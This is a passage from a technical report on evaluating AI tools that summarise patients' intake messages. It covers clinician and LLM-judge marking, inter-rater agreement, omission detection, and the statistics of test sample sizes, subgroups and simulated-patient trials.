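| Lost sight in right eye yesterday (red flag) | 5 | Changed: blurred, and no mention of which eye |
| Lasted five minutes, then came back | 2 | Kept |

The summary keeps seven of the ten facts, so its recall is 70%. Weighting the facts by importance lowers recall to 50% (12 of 24 points). Recall for red flags alone is zero. Testers should report the red-flag figure separately, because several minor facts can offset a lost red flag even in a weighted average.

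The result depends on how precisely clinicians write the list. If they wrote "jaw pain" and "eye problem", this summary would pass on both red flags. The result also depends on how finely they divide the facts. Three of the ten facts here are about the headache, which raises the score of any tool that describes headaches well.

The marker then checks every statement in the summary against the message. The message supports eight of the 11 statements. "Blurred vision" contradicts what she wrote, and nothing in the message supports "no fever" or "no weight loss". "Jaw ache" passes this check because her jaw does ache. Only the first check reveals that the summary omits the chewing, so testers need both checks.

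The weights given to details also need written rules. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two language models grading the importance of the same details agreed barely more often than chance. Agreement was much better with written rules, although one of the models and the set of details had also changed. A clinician from outside the study used the rules to grade 12 findings and gave the same grade for nine and an adjacent grade for the other three.

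### Clinicians as markers

Clinicians can miss errors too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and they caught omissions about as often as false statements. A list of facts to check should help, because the marker looks for each fact in turn instead of forming a general impression.

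MEDAI-LLM-SUMM calls for at least two independent experts to mark each summary, and for studies to describe how they blinded the experts. Independent experts don't see each other's marks. Blinded experts don't know which tool, version or person wrote each summary, and they see the summaries in random order. If they knew that the developer had just fixed a problem with jaw pain, they might mark the new version's summaries more generously.

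Testers then measure how often the markers agree. Suppose two clinicians mark 100 summaries as safe or unsafe:

| | Second clinician: safe | Second clinician: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **First clinician: safe** | 85 | 5 |
| **First clinician: unsafe** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds good. But each calls 90% of summaries safe, so they would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

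> Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The chance that both say "safe" is 0.9 × 0.9, and the chance that both say "unsafe" is 0.1 × 0.1. They would therefore agree 82% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. This describes their agreement much better than the raw figure of 90% does, because they agreed on only five of the 15 summaries that either thought unsafe.

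In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians marked five models' answers as correct or not. They agreed on 80% to 89% of answers, depending on the model, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.56 to 0.66. They agreed far less on how difficult each question was. Markers are probably more consistent when asked about specific facts than when asked for impressions.

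A third clinician can settle disagreements, but testers should keep the original marks because they show where the rules are unclear. If one marker accepts "jaw ache" as a fair version of "jaw pain on chewing" and the other doesn't, the testers need to clarify the rule before anyone marks the next batch.

Markers must also be fluent in the patient's language. Suppose a clinician who reads only English uses a machine translation to mark summaries of the Spanish-English message. If the translation turns "se me fue la vista" into feeling faint, and the tool makes the same mistake, the summary will match the translation and pass. If a clinic has no bilingual clinician, a bilingual colleague can list the facts and explain any ambiguous phrases before a clinician weights them. A professional interpreter would be better than a staff member who learned some Spanish at school.

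### A programme with 6,234 clinicians

The largest marking effort described here is Hippocratic AI's test of its own product, Polaris. This voice agent educates patients, follows up with them and handles administrative tasks, but does not diagnose. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* describes how 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians, all licensed in the United States, helped evaluate over 307,000 calls across four versions of the system.

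Evaluators flagged possible errors in a call, internal nurses reviewed the flags, and physicians decided the cases that needed a further opinion. The reviewers graded errors from minor inaccuracies to serious safety concerns, and the developer used the results to improve the next version.

The share of calls with correct medical advice rose from about 80.0% in the earliest version to 96.79%, 98.75% and 99.38% in the next three. Incorrect advice that could cause minor harm fell from 1.32% to 0.13% and then 0.07%. Advice that could cause severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10% before falling to 0.00%, so a version that gave correct advice more often was not necessarily safer in the most serious cases.

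The scale is impressive, and sending only flagged calls to senior reviewers is a sensible use of their time. But this design can't correct errors that nobody flags. To estimate how many there are, a developer would need to send senior reviewers a random sample of unflagged calls too. The 0.00% rate is also rounded, so there could be up to four severe errors in every 100,000 calls. The headline rates also don't measure how well the system would summarise a patient's account or understand patients who mix languages.

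### Language models as markers

Few clinics could recruit thousands of clinicians, so many testers use an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's outputs. The testers give the judge the patient's account, the summary and marking instructions. They may have it give an overall score, mark the summary on each point of a written rubric, or choose between two summaries.

Testers need to guard against judges' biases, such as favouring whichever summary comes first. Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025), in *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, had GPT-4 compare pairs of summaries without telling it which model wrote each one. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and a summary won only if it was preferred both times. The researchers also ran the judge several times and took the majority verdict.

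Testers check a judge by comparing its marks with those of clinicians, and the result can depend heavily on how they count agreement. Four medical experts all marked the same 246 pairs of summaries, and all four agreed only 19.2% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but by a rough calculation, a judge that guessed at random would have done so about 60% of the time. This is because there were only three possible answers (the first summary, the second or a tie), and the experts' answers usually included at least two of them.

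*MedCaseAgent* (2026), a study of automatically written case reports on rare diseases, also defined agreement generously, counting a judge and a clinician as agreeing if their scores were within two points on a ten-point scale. By this rule, they agreed on omissions in 26 of 30 assessments. A judge's 8 and a clinician's 6 would count as agreement even if the clinician gave 6 because an important symptom was missing. The study is the only evidence in this report on judges and rare conditions, and 30 assessments of case reports provide little evidence about patients' messages.

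A judge may also be reliable on some criteria but not others. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians, in which even the best judge matched the clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria. It recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. Agreement on grammar or tone does not show that the judge can detect a missing red flag.

### The same verdict for different reasons

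A model used to mark answers can reach the same verdict as a clinician for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as judges of whether a chatbot's answer to a patient left out anything important. When a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases. Their reasons partly overlapped in 45.2% of cases and were entirely different in 30.2%.

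One question was about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician objected that the answer didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge faulted the answer for not listing warning signs and conditions that make exercise unsafe. A developer who followed the judge's comments would have made the answer longer without adding the warning the clinician wanted.

The judges were also poor at separating complete answers from incomplete ones. Given one of each, they would score the complete answer higher between 49% and 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding worked examples to the instructions made the judges flag more answers, but did not make them better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers.

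GPT-5 Mini compared the judges' reasons with the clinicians', so the 24.6% is a model's estimate. The answers were also advice to patients, and whether advice is complete is a matter of opinion. A summary can be checked against its source, which should make the judge's task easier.

In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians and language models each wrote marking rubrics for the same consultations, and the researchers used the rubrics to rank an AI scribe's notes. Agreement between a clinician's ranking and a model's was similar to agreement between two clinicians' rankings. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order), was typically 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician and a model, and 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians.

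These results are compatible with DeLucia and colleagues' findings. A judge can be useful for choosing the better of two versions of a tool, because its mistakes partly cancel out over many notes, but this doesn't help an individual patient whose summary omits her loss of vision. Agreement between the clinicians was also modest, so a judge that matches it has not met a demanding standard.

### Omissions, and how to find more of them

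For an intake summariser, the most important question is whether a judge can find a missing fact. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested this with 500 pairs of notes, each pair identical except for one planted error. The researchers removed a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered one in the other 202.

The comparison covered eight versions of the usual method, in which a judge reads the transcript and the note and gives an overall verdict or score. When the flawed note contained added or altered facts, the judges scored it below the correct note 79% to 94% of the time. This fell to 50% to 63% for omissions, even when the instructions told the judges to look for missing information. Repeating the question eight times and combining the answers helped only slightly, probably because an omission leaves no incorrect text in the note for the judge to identify.

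Fact-level marking worked better. In one method, a model worked in steps, listing the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, grading their importance, and then checking whether each was in the note. Another method put similar instructions into a single request and let the model reason at greater length. The table shows how often each method flagged a note.

| Method | Notes with an omission | Correct notes (false alarms) |
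|---|---|---|
| Best judge giving one overall score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps, flagging any missing critical fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single request to list and check the facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The two fact-level methods caught 39.7% and 58.9% of omissions graded critical. This is a clear improvement, but still far too low to approve a tool without clinicians.

How testers combine the results also affects how many omissions they catch. The stepwise method checked about 38 facts per note, so one missing fact barely changed the average. Correct notes covered 95.3% of the facts, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. In a smaller set of notes, flagging every note that missed a critical fact caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission. A cut-off on the average caught 7.6% with the same number of false alarms.

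These results call for caution, partly because the lead researcher works for Composo, a company that runs LLM judges. The researchers chose the flagging rules for the two better methods after seeing some of the results. They also built the test by listing facts, which could favour a method that does the same. However, a separately written fact-checking method did about as well at telling the notes apart. On real notes from commercial scribes, the cut-off for the single-request method no longer worked and had to be reset.

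A clinic can run a similar test on its own judge. It could take 50 summaries that clinicians have approved, delete a red flag from a copy of each, and count how many of the 100 summaries the judge marks correctly. It should do this separately for each stratum, including rare conditions and mixed-language messages.

### Judges in other languages

The evidence on languages other than English is mixed and covers only a few languages. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini and trained annotators marked the same points in English and Chinese conversations and agreed on 95.4% of them overall. Agreement was slightly lower in Chinese in every category, with the largest gaps on how well the tested model interpreted clinical information (93.6%, against 96.0% in English) and on its use of context (91.1%, against 93.6%). All the marked answers came from one model, and the percentages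 include agreement by chance.

*ClinConsensus* (2026) compared judges' marks for Chinese medical answers with those of two groups of physicians, one mostly junior and the other mostly senior. On a version of the F1 measure, GPT-5.1 scored 0.78 against the junior group and 0.74 against the senior one. A judge trained for the task scored 0.84 and 0.81, so it also matched the junior group more closely. A developer who checks a judge only against junior doctors could therefore overestimate how well it matches experienced ones.

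Neither study covers romanised text or messages that mix languages. A judge may also share the weaknesses of the tool it marks, especially if both use the same model. A model that misreads a Spanish phrase when writing a summary may well misread it again when marking one. Testers should have bilingual clinicians mark outputs for romanised or mixed-language messages until they have evidence that a judge can do so.

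### Learning from doctors' summaries

Listing every fact is practical for a short message but expensive for a hospital record. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, tried to reduce the cost by learning what doctors usually include. They used 5,000 hospital admissions at one academic medical centre, with 2.9 million sentences of notes and a summary of each stay written by a clinician. Their method works as follows:

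1. GPT-5-mini compares each sentence in the notes with the clinician's summary and labels it as absent, indirectly reflected or directly included.
2. A smaller model learns from these labels to predict which sentences a clinician would include.
3. When an AI tool summarises a new admission, the smaller model picks the 100 sentences most likely to belong in the summary.
4. A language model checks whether the AI summary covers each of them, and the system lists the ones it doesn't cover as possible omissions.

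The researchers compared this with a similar system in which GPT-5-mini judged the importance of every sentence. For 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, two clinicians reviewed up to ten possible omissions per admission from each system, without knowing which system each came from.

| | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| Possible omissions reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 (56.4%) | 83 (33.2%) |
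| Confirmed by both | 71 (28.4%) | 17 (6.8%) |
| Confirmed by at least one, per summary | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Agreement between clinicians | 72.0% | 73.6% |
| Kappa | 0.43 | 0.18 |

OmitEHR found more real omissions, and each summary took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents to check. Using a language model for both steps cost about six times as much. The last two rows show why percentage agreement is not enough. The clinicians agreed about equally often on both lists, but on the GPT-5-mini list most of their agreement was on rejecting items, and kappa was much lower.

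The main gap is recall, because nobody knows how many omissions both systems missed. The clinicians judged only the omissions that the systems found, since reading entire records of about 580 sentences each would have taken too long. The review also included no sentences already known to be unimportant or covered, which would have shown how readily the clinicians confirmed an omission. Each item came with a short explanation written by a language model, which may have influenced the clinicians' judgments.

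OmitEHR may also be weakest for patients with rare diseases, who most need the protection of a safety test. It learns from doctors' past summaries, which seldom include the details that identify a rare disease. If doctors often recorded jaw pain without mentioning chewing, the model would learn to leave out chewing too. For an intake message with ten facts, testers can avoid this risk by checking all ten.

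*CARE* (2026), an earlier system, has language models judge how important each source sentence is and whether the summary covers it. It then sets its cut-offs statistically so that the expected error rate stays below a limit the user chooses, with separate controls for omissions and hallucinations. That guarantee depends on new cases resembling the ones used to set the cut-offs, so cut-offs set on English records may not keep errors below the limit for Spanish-English messages.

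### What published studies report

A clinic that reads a vendor's study needs to know how the researchers marked the outputs, but many studies don't give enough detail. The MEDAI-LLM-SUMM team reviewed 216 publications and found that 98% did not refer to any reporting standard. They rated 89% at high risk of bias, mainly for poor documentation of instructions, model versions and evaluation methods.

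In a review cited by the checklist, Bednarczyk and colleagues found that only two of 30 summarisation studies (7%) had tested a model on data from an institution or population not involved in developing it. Of the 30 studies, 87% used only English text, and half used data from intensive care. Such studies give a clinic little basis for predicting how a tool will handle patients who type in two languages on their phones.

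Eleven specialists unanimously agreed on the checklist's 24 items, four of which are optional. Under it, researchers should report how they made the reference summaries, how many experts marked the outputs and how well those experts agreed. If they used an LLM judge, they should name the model and version, publish its instructions, and compare its marks with human marks. They should also describe where the judge and the experts disagreed, which would expose a judge that does well on average but overlooks missing symptoms.

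The checklist's authors all work at one research centre in Moscow. A study can follow every item on the checklist and still produce poor results. The checklist also gives less attention to omissions than to hallucinations. It has a separate item for detecting hallucinations, but lists keeping critical information only among several clinical measures that a study "may include". A clinic should therefore ask a vendor for the recall on red flags and the list of facts it is based on.

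## How many test cases are enough

A vendor may report that its tool missed no red flags in testing. How reassuring that is depends on how many cases the testers used, how they chose them, and whether the cases were really separate. In the examples below, a miss is a summary that leaves out a red flag or changes its meaning.

### No misses in 100 cases

Suppose a tool's true miss rate is p. Each case then has a chance of 1 − p of passing, and if the cases are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want the highest miss rate that could still plausibly give a clean result. By convention, they use the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

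> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
>
> p ≈ 3 ÷ n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

With no misses in 100 cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper 95% bound). A tool that missed 3% of red flags would show no misses in a 100-case test about one time in 20. Finding no events in a small study, such as the absence of safety stops in Brodeur and colleagues' clinic study, therefore puts an upper limit on the risk but doesn't show that there is none.

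To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, testers need 299 cases in each group of cases, with no misses. Drug safety specialists likewise apply this sample-size rule separately to age and sex groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

The same reasoning applies to kinds of message that testers have never seen. If a clinic's last 10,000 messages include none in Tamil, Tamil could still make up about 0.03% of its messages. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses the general problem.

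### When the tool misses some

If there are misses, testers can calculate an exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper-Pearson interval. For k misses in n cases, the 95% interval runs between two rates:

> Lower limit: the miss rate at which k or more misses would happen 2.5% of the time
>
> Upper limit: the miss rate at which k or fewer misses would happen 2.5% of the time

Statistical software calculates both limits of the interval. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots adapt to a user's state, human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, a rate of 3.6% with an interval from 1.9% to 6.1%. One model had 3 failures in 90 cases, almost the same rate, but its interval is wider, from 0.7% to 9.4%.

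The same calculation applies to safeguards. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, proposes crediting a safeguard only with the lowest success rate that the evidence supports. The hazard score in the earlier example assumed that a nurse catches nine of every ten omitted reports of vision loss. If that figure comes from her catching 18 out of 20, the lower 95% bound is only 72%. The chance of an unnoticed omission could then be about 1.7% (6% × 28%) instead of 0.6%, which raises the hazard score from 4 back to 8.

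A larger test can allow some misses and still show that the rate is below 1%:

| Misses allowed | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they planned to run 299 cases but would add 174 more if they found one miss, to try to pass on the second row, a tool that misses 1% of red flags would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the developer fixes the tool after a miss, the testers need new cases, because the fix may work only on the old ones.

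The smallest test also fails many good tools. A tool with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a formula for choosing a test size that reduces this problem. By that formula, a test of about 2,000 cases would give this tool an 80% chance of passing and a tool that misses 1% only a 5% chance.

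### Why a random sample is not enough

A condition seen in 1 of 2,000 visits will appear about five times in a random sample of 10,000. Even if the tool catches all five, its true miss rate for that condition could be as high as 45%. To collect 299 cases at random, testers would need almost 600,000 visits.

Testers therefore oversample, which means including far more rare cases than the clinic would normally see. They start as they would for ordinary stratified sampling, which *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) recommends for AI products so that a test reflects real use. Testers and an expert in the field first decide which characteristics might affect the tool's performance. They then use past records to find each group's real share and choose cases at random within each group, but take more cases from the rare groups than their real shares would give.

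An oversampled test contains the wrong mix of patients, so testers have to reweight the results before they quote an overall rate:

> Overall miss rate = sum of (each group's real share × its miss rate)

In the following example, each message belongs to only one group, and each share is a fraction of all messages that contain a red flag.

| Group | Real share | Test cases | Misses | Miss rate | Share × rate |
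|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.485% |
| Rare condition | 1% | 400 | 80 | 20% | 0.200% |
| Mixed language | 2% | 400 | 40 | 10% | 0.200% |
| Overall | 100% | 1,200 | 122 | | 0.885% |

Dividing 122 by 1,200 gives 10.2%, which is far above this clinic's overall rate because two-thirds of the test cases came from groups that make up 3% of its messages. Reweighting the groups to match the clinic's messages gives 0.885%. The tool would therefore pass a 1% limit on the overall rate even though it misses one rare case in five, so the limit has to apply to each group as well as to the total.

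The overall miss rate also depends on which kinds of messages the clinic receives. If 5% of the messages were in mixed language and 94% were ordinary, the same tool would have a rate of 1.17% and fail.

Oversampling doesn't make the overall rate precise. In this example, the rate of 0.885% has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, nearly all of it from the ordinary group because that group's share is so large. With 4,000 ordinary cases instead of 400, the margin would shrink to about 0.2 points. Extra rare cases would hardly change it, though they are essential for any claim about rare conditions.

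### Modelling the conditions of use

Wiesbrock shows how the mix of test cases affects measured accuracy, using the example of software that tells cats from dogs. The software recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. With Germany's real mix of cats and dogs, accuracy would be 90.7%.

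Wiesbrock proposes writing down the conditions of use as a statistical model. Testers list what can vary, divide each item into classes, estimate how common each class is, and describe how the items depend on one another. Software then works out how likely each combination is and draws test cases accordingly. His example is a driverless train, with tracks, signals and weather. For an intake tool, the items could be the patient's age, language and complaint, and whether she types or speaks. If older patients mix languages more often than younger ones, treating age and language mixing as independent and multiplying their shares would undercount older patients who mix languages, like our 71-year-old.

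Wiesbrock suggests subdividing the classes until all the cases in a class are about equally likely to fail. If a tool handles Spanish well with accents and badly without them, "Spanish" is too broad a class. Testers can also reweight old results to fit a new model, but only if the old test included every class that matters, because reweighting can't supply results for a class with no cases.

Wiesbrock also wants safety limits to apply to each group separately. In his example, a train is allowed to miss at most 1 person in 100 million. It misses 2 in 100 million people with dark skin but far fewer people with light skin, and because the two groups are equally large, it still roughly meets the limit on average.

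The report shows how to build such a model but doesn't test it in a clinic, where many of the shares would be guesses. Wiesbrock also argues that a single failed test is weak evidence about an AI system, partly because developers can't fix individual errors as they can in ordinary software. That reason applies less to intake tools, since a short set of instructions stopped models from giving home-care advice too early in tests by Hua and colleagues. If a tool repeatedly leaves out lost vision, the developer should try to fix the error, however rare it is.

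### Ten rewrites are not ten patients

Testers can reach 299 quickly by rewriting a few cases many times, but if a tool drops the 71-year-old's jaw pain from one version of her message, it will probably drop it from the next. The effective number of cases allows for this:

> Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of messages, m is the number of versions of each case, and r is the correlation between results on versions of the same case. The correlation is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if they are always the same. With 30 cases, 10 versions of each and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 300 ÷ 5.5, or about 55.

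If the tool misses nothing in these 300 messages, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 5.5%, not 1%. More rewrites would barely help. With 1,000 rewrites of each case, the effective number would still be below 60, whereas adding 30 new cases with 10 rewrites each would double the current number to about 109.

The assumed correlation of 0.5 may be too low. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a set of questions about industrial maintenance, includes many variants built from the same rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between results on these variants was 0.87 to 0.91. With a correlation of 0.9, the 300 messages above would count as only 33.

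Running the same message repeatedly adds even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same model gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. *GYROval* (2026), which tests models' cultural values with 225 scenarios and 6,750 runs, reports that treating every run as independent would make the margin of error about 5.5 times too small.

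Reports therefore need to state what they counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines Anthropic's published results for Claude 2, an old model. Four of 328 prompts led to a harmful response, which gives a confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that do so. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so the interval doesn't measure a user's risk from a single response.

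A simple solution is to count cases instead of messages. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) averages the results from all variants of a scenario and treats the scenario as one observation. Kaur also warns against putting an effective number such as 55 into the exact interval, which is designed for whole, independent cases. Doing so is fine for a rough estimate like the 5.5% above, but a published bound should come from a statistical model that allows for the correlation.

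### Combinations and small groups

The 71-year-old has a rare condition and mixes languages. A tool could do well on each of these separately and still fail on the combination, for example because it recognizes the English description of jaw claudication but not the Spanish one. If 1% of messages involve a rare condition and 2% mix languages, and the two are unrelated, only 1 message in 5,000 will have both.

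Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Five types of condition, four languages and three styles of wording make 60 combinations, which would take 17,940 cases at 299 each. Even large datasets can have too few patients in some combinations. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) used records of more than 250,000 intensive-care admissions to compare how well two models predicted deaths in 158 groups of patients. Of the groups defined by one characteristic, 75% had enough patients for a reliable comparison. This fell to 31% for groups defined by two characteristics and 0% for groups defined by three.

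Checking many small groups also produces false alarms. If testers check 20 groups and flag any result that would happen by chance only 5% of the time, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing is wrong. In one of Adu Bonsu's simulations of two equally good models, the method reported a difference 61% of the time with only 25 patients in a group, compared with the 29% that the standard approximation had predicted.

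Statistical corrections reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. In PresenceBench, models instructed in one way had 6 safety failures in 72 cases, compared with 1 in 72 without those instructions. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 11.6% of the time. Correcting for the other comparisons raised that figure to 57.9%.

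A tool can also look safer than it is when tested on small groups. One that misses 20% of red flags has about an 11% chance of getting through ten cases without a miss, so if it has that miss rate in 20 groups of ten cases each, about two groups will show no misses. Corrections for false alarms add to the problem by making real failures harder to flag. None of Adu Bonsu's 158 groups met the full criteria for high priority, but the paper cautions that this doesn't mean there were no important differences.

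Suppose a tool's true miss rate is exactly 1% in each of 20 groups, and a vendor tests it on 299 cases from each. The vendor has a 64% chance of finding no misses in at least one group and can advertise that result. A clinic that requires all 20 groups to pass avoids this problem, because each group for which the tool is unsafe has at most a 5% chance of passing. A buyer should therefore ask for the results from every group the vendor tested.

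It also helps to decide in advance which results will count. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of clinical language models, names one main result in its plan and corrects the others for multiple comparisons. For an intake tool, testers could choose a few dangerous combinations, such as sight-threatening disease in Spanish-English messages, and write enough cases for each. They can still look at other combinations, but should confirm anything they find on new cases.

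Testers won't think to list every group in which a tool performs poorly. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used software to sort chest X-rays into 15 groups without telling it which characteristics to use. A model that detects enlarged hearts was 61% to 92% accurate in these groups, compared with 80% to 94% in groups defined by labels such as age, sex and camera angle. The software used the model's predictions to form the groups, which probably exaggerates the differences. In the group with the lowest accuracy, for instance, the model had classified almost every heart as enlarged. But a similar search of patients' messages could suggest strata that testers hadn't thought of.

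### What 520 harmless results can prove

Kaur's main subject is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Kaur asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind about two possible harm rates. The answer is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under each rate:

> Likelihood ratio = [(1 − higher rate) ÷ (1 − lower rate)]ⁿ

Harmless results on all 520 prompts would be only weak evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. This would happen 59% of the time at a rate of 0.1% and 77% of the time at 0.05%. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.77, and a ratio of 1 would mean no evidence. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would now put the chance of the higher one at 44% instead of 50%.

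One harmful result in 520 would raise that chance to 61%, so for harms this rare, a single failure is more informative than no failures. The reverse is true for more common harms. If the rate of harm is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 harmless results cut the chance that it is 1% from 50% to about 7%.

The table shows how many clean results different claims require, by Kaur's calculations.

| Claim | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
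|---|---|---|---|
| The true rate is below this one (95% bound) | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds of this rate, compared with half of it, have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The same odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur's mathematics is sound, but the result depends on which rates are compared. It is hard to distinguish a rate from half that rate. The same 520 results are strong evidence against a harm rate of 1% if the alternative is 0.1%, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.009. They also put an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate. Kaur's argument is therefore a good reason for testers to state which rates they have ruled out, but it doesn't justify dismissing clean results.

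All these figures assume that the test cases resemble real use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of red-team prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Clean results on 299 neatly typed Spanish-English messages wouldn't put any limit on the miss rate for messages with missing accents and misspelled words.

### What searching adds

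A random test estimates how often a tool fails, but may miss a rare failure entirely. Testers can also search for failures by changing their cases in response to what the tool gets wrong. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends this adaptive testing because random tests rarely detect harm to small groups.

Searching works well when failures cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on maths problems, creating about 100,000 versions of each problem by changing the names and numbers. In their clearest examples, a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of a model's failures. One model repeatedly failed when a problem contained the fraction 2/7. The researchers repeatedly shifted their sampling towards values that caused failures, then reweighted the results to estimate the overall failure rate.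 This took up to 156 times fewer runs than random testing.

An intake tool is harder to search, because nobody can list all the messages patients might send or check each summary automatically. The reweighted estimate can also be badly wrong. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that reweighting can count only failures that the search produced. If testers search among typing errors and never try Spanish, their estimate will leave out every failure caused by Spanish. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the estimate also becomes unstable when the search covers some kinds of failure too thinly. But it also notes that a search can reveal specific ways a model fails, which developers can use even without a reliable rate.

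Finding no failures in a search can also be strong evidence that a tool is acceptable. Suppose a team of searchers would find a failure in 90% of unsafe tools but only 10% of acceptable ones. If they find none, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.11. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the searchers would also find a failure in 85% of acceptable tools, the ratio is 0.67, which is much weaker evidence. The whole search counts as one trial, however many messages it involves, because each attempt builds on the last.

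Testers can check how well their searchers find faults by giving them one version of the tool with a known fault, such as never recording which eye is affected, and another that the testers have good reason to trust. Kaur found that developers often build models with known faults but almost never report how often their tests detect those faults.

Suppose testers searching for failures find that the tool omits jaw pain whenever a patient blames her teeth. They don't yet know how many patients this affects, and they shouldn't add the failures they found to the random test, because that would inflate the miss rate. But the developer now has a specific fault to fix, and the testers have a new stratum to test. After the fix, they can write new messages in which patients blame their teeth, their age or a bad night's sleep, and measure how often the tool still omits the symptom.

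## Trials with simulated patients, volunteers and real patients

Most of the tests described so far give the tool a finished account. But many intake tools also ask questions, and patients often leave out what nobody asks about. If the 71-year-old's first message mentions only her headache and her teeth, the tool has to ask about her eyesight to learn that she lost it.

A fixed script can't test this, because the patient's next message is the same whatever the tool asks. When Hua and colleagues used a simulated patient who answered only what was asked, the models mostly failed to uncover the vomiting patient's diabetes. In a second case, the patient thought they had pulled a calf muscle, and in all six runs the models learned of the long car ride that made a blood clot more likely. Testers need an interactive case for each red flag, because a model that asks the right question about one danger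 can still miss it for another.

Each interactive case needs rules for what the patient reveals and when. For the 71-year-old, they might look like this:

| Fact | When she mentions it |
|---|---|
| New headache; thinks her teeth are the problem | In her first message |
| Jaw hurts when she chews and eases with rest | If asked about her jaw, or what brings the pain on |
| Lost the sight in her right eye for five minutes | Only if asked about her eyes or sight; "Anything else?" gets "no thats it" |
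| Weight loss | If asked, "not sure, my skirts feel a bit loose" |

With rules like these, testers can tell a failure to ask from an omission in the summary.

Testers can take five steps between a fixed test set and routine use: patients simulated by a language model, actors playing patients, volunteers given scenarios, silent running and supervised use. The later steps are closer to real care, but they cost more and give testers less control over which cases the tool is tested on.

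### Patients played by a language model

In *AIPatient Arena*, Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built simulated patients from the intensive-care records of 437 adults. Software turned each record into a database of symptoms, past illnesses and medicines, which the simulated patient used to answer questions. The model under test played the doctor. It asked one question at a time for up to 15 turns, then wrote a summary, a diagnosis and a treatment plan. GPT-5 checked for a fixed list of failures and deducted points for each one it found. The table shows scores out of 5 for five of the eight criteria.

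| | Range across 12 models | GPT-5.5 |
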